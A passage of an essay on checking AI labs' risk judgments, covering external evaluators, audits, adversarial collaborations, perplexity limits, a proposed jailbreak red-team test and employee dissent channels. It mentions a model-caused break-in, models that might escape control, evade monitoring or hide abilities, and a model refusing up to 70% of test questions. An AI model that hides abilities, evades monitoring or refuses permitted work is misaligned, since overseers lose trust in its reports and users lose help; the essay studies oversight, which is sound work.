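Reviewers also have incentives to raise alarm. A finding of danger brings attention, and possibly donations and more work. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it needs donors who think its work matters, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses dangers that arise during its internal use, and mentions that Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument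 looks right, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Apollo's interest in the conclusion is a weak reason to reject it, as a lab's would be.

A lab may also have a commercial interest in its reviewer. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessment is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers debug training, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. The assessment may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's judgment than METR's or Apollo's work.

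It is also unclear whether anyone knows how to do these reviews. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare accounts with a rulebook, a reviewer of a risk report has to rely on judgment, which leaves room for the reviewer's own motivated reasoning. Cotra's remedy is to publish more of the evidence so that other people can argue about it, which heavy redaction makes harder.

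### Proposals for stronger reviews

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The best current practice reaches only the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

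An auditor looking for motivated reasoning would have to ask how a lab reached its decisions and which evidence it rechecked. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover how companies make safety decisions, and they want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of using the ones the company prefers.

Proposals to protect auditors' independence include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the US created in 2002 to oversee accountants. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from going easy on clients.

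Companies would get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but they have an incentive to point out only the errors that hurt them, which is another case of unequal scrutiny. Reviewers could reduce this bias by rechecking a few favourable findings for each unfavourable one that a company disputes.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on evaluators who work inside a lab. It identifies two early examples, both small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring systems. In the summer, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model responsible. The evaluators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

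Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work in the labs continuously, see what comparable employees see, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A lab that refuses a request for information should give its reasons. The lab could redact sensitive material under a narrow rule, but the evaluator would control the text and flag any redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the lab's board or another oversight body, and eventually to government. A named senior employee would answer for the lab's response. These rules would help with access, publication and follow-up, but they would not settle who picks and pays the evaluators.

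Lawmakers have begun to require outside audits without settling who chooses and pays the auditor. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with it. If that means developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois has adopted the arrangement under which 29% of audits in Gujarat were false.

A version of the Gujarat reform would be possible for AI. Labs could pay into a common fund, and a public body could draw an evaluator for each risk report from an accredited list. The list would be short at first, and some evaluators would lack the expertise or security for certain jobs, so the draw could not be fully random. Even if only two teams were qualified, drawing between them would stop a lab from picking the one it preferred. Anthropic has said it will propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators,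 including how to fund them and keep them independent.

According to Neely, Anthropic also wants to eventually give several evaluators its deepest level of access, with each publishing its own analysis. If they studied the same evidence separately, their disagreements would show how much a verdict depends on the evaluator. This would help most if at least one evaluator did not share the background or friends of METR's staff.

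## Adversarial collaboration and scored forecasts

A reviewer who shares a lab's outlook may share its blind spots, but an opponent probably won't. Opponents have their own biases, though, and public argument seldom settles a dispute, because each side picks its evidence and decides afterwards what the evidence means. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the research together and agree beforehand on which test will settle the question.

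### The Linda experiments

The best-known protocol comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They disagreed about a fictional woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. In earlier studies, most people had judged Linda more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

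Daniel Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda matched a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them had misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means people who are either. Hertwig expected the error to disappear if the wording was clearer and people estimated how many of 100 such women fitted each description.

In outline, their protocol works like this:

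1. The two sides agree on a first study, and each names results that would change its mind at least somewhat.
2. An arbiter records these predictions, and how each side would interpret a result it did not expect.
3. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
4. Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
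5. They publish a single article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree.

Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. Some groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers. Other groups estimated how many were both bank tellers and feminists, each with one of several wordings. A higher average for the combined description meant that people were making the error.

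| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Combined with "and" | With "and are" | With "who are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One unrelated job to judge as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 34.6 |
| 2. Nothing else to judge (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| 3. Five other descriptions to rank (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | Not tested |

The first experiment went against Hertwig and also surprised Kahneman, who had agreed that "who are" would remove the error. Hertwig suspected that the unrelated job had affected the answers, and when the researchers removed that job, the error vanished with both of his wordings. The error came back when they added five other descriptions to test Kahneman's suspicion that people reason more analytically about a single one. Each man had found a fault in the result he disliked and designed an experiment that supported him.

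The two sides still disagreed at the end. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study with a pre-registered plan, and their results, reported in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, were closer to Kahneman's position. Three researchers had already resolved a dispute about goal-setting in much the same way in 1988. Mellers and colleagues, who had thought the method was new, apologised to them in *Erratum* (2001).

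### Why an advance commitment helps

Little and Nunnari objected to most evidence of motivated reasoning, arguing that we can't judge how far people should change their minds unless we know how much weight the new information deserved. In an adversarial collaboration, the participants say how much weight they would give the new information before they see it.

Suppose a critic puts the chance that criminals will do serious harm with a new model at 30%, and says that a clean result on a particular test would lower it to 10%. That would cut the odds from 3:7 to 1:9, a factor of nearly 4. If the result is clean and the critic then says 25%, the odds have fallen by a factor of only about 1.3. The critic may have learned something else in the meantime or noticed a real flaw in the test. Otherwise, the critic has given an unwelcome result less weight than they said they would, and anyone can calculate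 the difference. The same check applies to a lab that promises to take a bad result seriously.

This does nothing about a motive that shaped the original 30%. It also fails if people are vague about what a result would mean, as a much larger collaboration on consciousness showed.

### How to lose and disagree about it

The Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) compared two theories of how the brain produces experience. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* explains that global neuronal workspace theory links consciousness to the broadcasting of information across much of the brain. Integrated information theory links it to how tightly a system's parts work as a whole, and predicts that it arises mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped neutral researchers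 pre-register the experiment, the predictions and how to interpret the results.

The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while an image was visible, but they did not. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025), which led the consortium, said the results challenged core assumptions of both theories.

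Supporters of integrated information theory wrote in their part of the published discussion that the results had corroborated the theory's overall claim about the back of the brain. They counted two of their three predictions as successes and admitted that the third, about synchronisation, had failed. The consortium, however, thought the third failure contradicted a central part of the theory. Both sides could reach their views without misreporting any data because the advance agreement was clearer about what would count against each prediction than about how much one failed prediction should count against the whole theory.

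The collaboration did not make the field friendlier either. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, after the first results came out, when more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

A lab that passed two safety tests and failed one could likewise say that most of the evidence supported a launch. To prevent this, the lab and its critic would have to agree beforehand which failure would be enough to delay the launch.

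### Twenty per cent and almost nothing

The closest thing to an adversarial collaboration on AI risk grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which found large disagreements between experts and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions), put it at 0.12%.

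After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They had to say how much each answer would change those estimates. The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

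The two groups started from different views of how the world works, and hardly anything that could happen by 2030 would test those views. Their forecasts were closer over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over that period, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when a catastrophe might happen and how bad an outcome had to be to count as one.

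The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), mentions the "limits of adversarial collaboration". I think the exercise is more useful than that suggests, at least as a warning to people who accuse labs of bias.

Few of the sceptics stood to gain from low estimates of AI risk, yet weeks of argument barely changed their estimates. A lab that stays unmoved by a critic's arguments is therefore not necessarily biased by its financial interests, since people without a financial stake can respond the same way.

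### Rivals as critics

A competing lab has the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to look for them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's released models, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it expected to help with misuse, but judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts.

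Praise for a rival is stronger evidence of a company's honesty here than criticism is. A company that wanted to make its competitor look bad would not have reported that the competitor's reasoning models behaved as well as its own. The criticism may still be correct, and the competitor can check it.

The exercise covered only models already on sale, so no launch depended on it. Each lab also knew that the other was testing its models at the same time, which may encourage leniency. Rivals are also unlikely to test a belief that benefits them both. Both labs justify their work by arguing that a careful company needs to be at the frontier, so neither has much reason to investigate whether that is true.

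### The perplexity exchange

In late 2026 the same two labs disagreed in public about how to measure AI progress for the purpose of limiting it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely words. Labs would agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

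In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The losses are OpenAI's own, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of a capability index.

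| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. And a limit on pretraining alone could lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

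One can easily construct a self-serving motive for either lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress came from later training. A cynic could say that OpenAI wants to limit pretraining because it has made progress without improving it. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved enormously since GPT-5.3, so a limit near today's level might now harm it greatly or protect a lead. Anthropic's preferred measures would count gains from reinforcement learning, which might hurt OpenAI. They would also count Anthropic's own gains, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

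Outsiders can't tell which of these stories is right, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. They can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, so they can't tell which lab would reach a given limit first. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Accepting that disadvantage is some evidence of sincerity, but a lab gives up little by supporting a limit that no one has specified.

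The labs disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and already listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. Both labs would therefore have predicted the pattern in Kaplan's figures, so the figures couldn't show which lab was right. A more useful test would measure how fast models improve when pretraining stays the same, since that determines how much a limit would slow progress.

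Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, came close to running that test on 19 open-weight models. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If this held for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of improvement. Kaplan's claim that perplexity misses a lot and OpenAI's claim that a limit could still matter would then both be right. Ivanov is unsure that the result would transfer, especially if a limit forced labs to put everything into later training.

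In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They nevertheless favoured the proposal if a reasonable third party ran it, and judged perplexity harder to game than a lab's promise to write a convincing safety argument. They thought a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every lab. If the labs agreed on the dataset and the limit before anyone calculated whose models the limit would stop, no lab could choose the rule to suit its position.

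The outside critics also stressed that labs could keep discovering better training methods during any pause and use them all when it ended, a point that rivals might prefer to leave alone. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan did raise this danger. Larsen and colleagues went further and wanted to restrict the discoveries too, which would burden both labs much more than a limit on finished models.

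### What a score can settle

In the experiments that exposed motivated reasoning most clearly, the researchers knew the right answer. Forecasts can also be checked against a right answer, once the outcome is known. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81.

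The Brier score, where lower is better, discourages deliberate exaggeration by rewarding forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. A sincere forecaster can still be wrong about p, but over enough questions the errors will be visible in the scores.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that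 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they had scored 94% by September.

The people with the most to gain from predicting fast progress were therefore the most accurate. Anyone who discounted their forecasts because of that financial interest would have been less accurate. The pattern predates Todd's sample. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that later happened.

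Company leaders had the advantage of seeing unreleased models, and they could partly make their own revenue forecasts come true. They may also have been lucky, because a leader who always predicts rapid progress will score well whenever progress is rapid, and 18 months of related AI forecasts are close to a single observation of one trend. The leaders' record shows that a convenient forecast can be accurate, but it would take a period of slow progress to distinguish those who follow the evidence from those who always predict rapid progress.

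A lab's good record of forecasting capabilities is also weak evidence about whether it understates danger. But many safety judgments can be scored directly. Suppose a lab gives each of 20 safeguards a 5% chance of failing within three months, when the true figure is 20%. The lab should expect one failure, but about four will occur. If the 5% figure were right and the safeguards failed independently, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of four or more failures, so a single quarter would probably give good reason to doubt the lab's figures.

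Catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts this way. In the earlier example, where the chance per release was either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, we would need roughly 330 safe releases in a row to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, but waiting for one is not an acceptable test. Forecasters also have little reason to care about their score on an event that might kill everyone.

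### A test for one launch

A lab might want to sell a model with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computer networks, while a critic says the safeguards are too weak. The lab and the critic can't test their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but they can test a claim that both estimates depend on, such as how long skilled attackers would need to find a universal jailbreak.

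The lab and the critic choose an arbiter whom both accept and who controls the data. The arbiter hires 25 attackers, some suggested by each side, for one 40-hour week, a total of 1,000 hours. Before the attackers start, the lab and the critic each publish the probability they give to every outcome, and they agree on what will follow from each one.

| First universal jailbreak | Lab's forecast | Critic's forecast | Result favours | Agreed consequence |
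|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 hours | 5% | 40% | Critic, 8 to 1 | No launch until new safeguards pass a repeat test |
| After 100 to 1,000 hours | 25% | 40% | Critic, 1.6 to 1 | Sale only to vetted customers |
| None in 1,000 hours | 70% | 20% | Lab, 3.5 to 1 | Launch, and the critic withdraws this objection |

Each side also states its current estimate of serious misuse and what that estimate would be after each result. If none of the three results would change the critic's estimate, the disagreement isn't about the jailbreak, and the two sides should find another test before spending money on this one.

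The attackers might fail because they aren't good enough, so the arbiter also gives them a version of the model with a weakness the arbiter knows about, without telling them which version is which. If they can't break that one either, their failure on the real one is little evidence that it is safe. The people who judge whether an answer would help a criminal don't know which version produced it or which side suggested the attacker.

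Each side may then ask for one further experiment by a set deadline, because the losing side will find fault with the first. The agreed consequence holds until the follow-up is complete. The arbiter publishes everything on a fixed date, even if one side has withdrawn. Six months later, the arbiter scores a second set of forecasts about what happened in use, such as how soon someone published a working jailbreak and how many accounts the lab closed for attempted attacks.

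A lab might protect itself from a very bad score by giving each outcome a probability of about one third. But it would then be admitting that it doesn't know how strong its safeguards are, just when it wants to tell customers that they are strong enough. A lab could have honest reasons to refuse the exercise entirely, such as the risk that a jailbreak leaks. Accepting the test but rejecting every consequence that could delay the launch would be harder to explain.

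## Dissent channels and what silence shows

Some of a lab's best-informed critics may already work there. Employees see results that never reach a risk report, and they know which tests the company decided not to run. METR needed special access to learn part of what many employees already know. An employee who argues against a profitable conclusion also risks something, such as a promotion, the goodwill of colleagues or the value of their shares.

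Employees have reasons not to object, so an objection is informative when one is made. Suppose 30% of employees who see a serious flaw in a safety argument would object to it, but only 2% of those who see none. An objection is then 15 times as likely from someone who has seen a flaw. Silence is much weaker evidence that there is no flaw, because 98% of those who see none would keep quiet, but so would 70% of those who see one, a ratio of only 1.4.

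A dissent channel is a protected way for staff to contest a risk judgment, inside or outside the organisation. It gets objections to people who can act on them and, if staff trust it, can also make silence more informative.

### Why people keep quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence is often a property of a whole organisation. Managers who fear criticism, or who assume that they know best and that unity is healthy, tend to centralise decisions and react badly to bad news. Employees compare notes and come to agree that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Managers then hear few objections and may take this as a sign that all is well. When Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The reason they gave most often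 was fear of being labelled negatively, for example as a troublemaker.

People may also keep quiet even if they have never had a hostile boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson used interviews and surveys to identify beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. Many people assume that a manager will take criticism of a project personally, and that nobody should embarrass the boss in public or go over the boss's head. They also expect speaking up to hurt their careers, and think they need solid data or a solution before they mention a problem. These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other influences. People can bring them from earlier jobs, so even tolerant managers at a lab may hear less than their staff know.

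The rule about solid data could do the most harm in AI safety, where much of the evidence is ambiguous. An engineer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability may have only a few odd transcripts. If engineers wait until they can prove such suspicions, their colleagues will hear mostly about the dangers that are easy to measure.

### Ten people who disagree

Suppose ten people at a lab privately think a model is not safe to release, and each decides independently whether to say so. If each has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 60% chance of speaking up, it is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%.

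If nobody had doubts, silence would be certain. Hearing nothing therefore favours "nobody disagrees" over "ten people disagree" by about 3 to 1 at the first lab, which is weak evidence, and by about 9,500 to 1 at the second, which is close to proof.

Outsiders rarely know which kind of lab they are looking at. Someone who thinks the two kinds are equally likely should expect ten doubters to stay silent about 17% of the time, which lowers the ratio to less than 6. Even someone who is 90% sure that staff speak freely gets a ratio of only about 29, because nearly all of the probability that ten doubters stay silent comes from the 10% chance that staff don't speak freely.

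People at a company don't decide independently whether to speak up. If ten people all saw a colleague lose a project after objecting, they may all draw the same lesson. In the extreme case, either all ten speak or none do. If the chance that they speak is 60%, the chance of silence is 40%, the same as for one person, so silence from all ten provides no more evidence than silence from one.

Silence means something only where staff know that dissent is safe and regularly use the channel for it. NASA, for example, has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and the system receives around 100,000 reports a year. If a new procedure drew no complaints there, that would be fairly reassuring, but we would learn almost nothing from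 the same silence on a lab hotline that has never received a report.

A lab could directly measure how likely staff are to report a flaw by circulating a draft safety argument with a deliberate mistake in the convenient direction, then counting how many of the people able to spot the mistake report it. The lab would have to remove the mistake before anyone relied on the draft, and staff might resent the trick. But the lab would learn how strongly a lack of objections suggests that an argument is sound.

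### Assigned critics and real ones

If employees won't volunteer objections, a manager can appoint someone to make them. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which someone argued that view as an assigned devil's advocate. Groups with an advocate either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. Real dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of these three kinds of advocate did.

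The advocate did worse even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument. Listeners may treat an assigned objection as a procedural step, something to answer and then forget. They also cannot tell whether the advocate would have taken any risk to make it. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. A lab that appoints a critic before each launch could therefore become more confident in a conclusion that no one has seriously challenged.

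These small-group experiments measured what people thought of, not whether they judged a danger correctly. Other research on business decisions has found that using a devil's advocate works better than simply accepting an expert's recommendation, so an assigned critic is probably better than none. The critic's objection may expose a bad argument, but the fact that the critic objected is no evidence of what the staff believe, because an assigned critic would object whether or not the staff had doubts.

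### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA about the next morning's launch. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold and let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, that of the coldest earlier launch.

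NASA's managers challenged the recommendation hard, and one said it appalled him. Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favour of launching, against the engineers' advice. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

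Someone who joined the call only for its last few minutes would have heard unanimous agreement to launch. The engineers had argued against launching less than an hour earlier, and nothing about the O-rings had changed since.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the burden of proof had been reversed. A contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it wasn't. The evidence was too thin to settle the question, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

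The evidence that temperature mattered was also stronger than the people on the call realised. They had looked mainly at earlier flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear link with temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. The dissenters were right but argued their case badly, so a company that listens only to objections with solid data would have ignored them too.

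The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the decision to a gradual process she called the normalisation of deviance, not to managers knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made the next piece of damage easier to accept. Thiokol's own engineers had taken part in this process, and people had mostly followed the rules.

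If Vaughan is right, much of the earlier silence was sincere. Some engineers did object before that night, including Boisjoly, who had warned Thiokol's management in writing six months earlier that the joint could cost lives. But most people who had come to see the damage as normal had no doubts to report, so even a completely safe channel would not have drawn objections from them.

In the Challenger case, everyone on the call could see that safety conflicted with the schedule, because waiting for warmer weather would be safer but would delay the launch. By contrast, when a lab decides that the safest course is also the most profitable, nobody seems to be giving up safety for money. A dissenter then has to show that the safety judgment itself is wrong, because asking colleagues to put safety first isn't enough when they believe they already have.

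The burden of proof still matters when safety and commercial interest point the same way, and it may shift more easily without anyone noticing, because no visible sacrifice prompts people to ask for proof. A lab can require evidence that a model is safe, or it can launch unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Anthropic followed up only with staff who had given alarming answers about Opus 4.6, so only those staff had to explain themselves. Vaughan's mechanism also applies. A lab that releases a model despite an unclear test result and sees nothing bad happen may accept the next unclear result more easily, even though a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters.

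### How NASA changed its rules

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. While the crew was still in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email in which he called this "bordering on irresponsible" and cited NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it up the chain of command. Despite the posters and his belief that lives were at stake, he followed the unspoken rule against going over his boss's head.

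NASA later set up a formal process for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. They send this document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The dissent can go as far as the head of the agency. NASA also gave its engineering and safety authorities reporting lines and funding separate from the projects they check.

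This makes speaking up an ordinary procedure instead of an act of defiance, and the joint document serves some of the purposes of an adversarial collaboration. It also creates a record of the disagreement. Before a shuttle launch in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because of the risk from foam. They chose not to appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The administrator approved the launch, and the crew came home safely. The safe return did not prove the two officials wrong, since they had warned of a risk without predicting a loss. Outsiders knew that senior people had objected and why they had not appealed.

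### From exit agreements to a whistleblower law

Until 2024, outsiders could infer very little from the silence of OpenAI's former staff. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from saying that it existed, so outsiders could not know that they should discount the silence.

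Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause on shares and that OpenAI had never used it, and he promised to fix it. The company told former employees that it would not hold them to the terms.

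In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI, did not feel free to use their names and signed anonymously.

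Both companies then changed their policies. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to give staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month and runs a hotline for anonymous reports.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, made some of this compulsory from January 2026. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

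The protection is narrower than it sounds:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models may fall outside it, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to a post on social media.
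- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. An employee who thinks the company's estimate of 1% should be 5% may not be sure of meeting that standard.

Disagreements of the last kind matter most for detecting motivated reasoning. A risk report can be biased without containing a false statement or breaking any law. Staff would need a channel for saying that the evidence is weaker than it appears in the report, or that nobody ran the most revealing test. NASA's process covers such disagreements, but a misconduct hotline may not.

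From 2027, the law requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports received from covered employees, which will give some evidence of whether people use these protections. Labs could go further by publishing how many concerns staff raised internally, how many were about risk judgments, and how many changed a decision. A lab that reported forty concerns might look worse than a competitor that reported none, but if its staff then raised no concerns about the next launch, their silence would be stronger evidence that they had none.

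### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not claim it was fake. Coxon also believed that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

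CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* reported that Coxon considered today's AI safe to use and expected the danger to come from future systems. He disputed the conclusion that a careful lab must lead, but not that Anthropic's current models were safe to release. In a post quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

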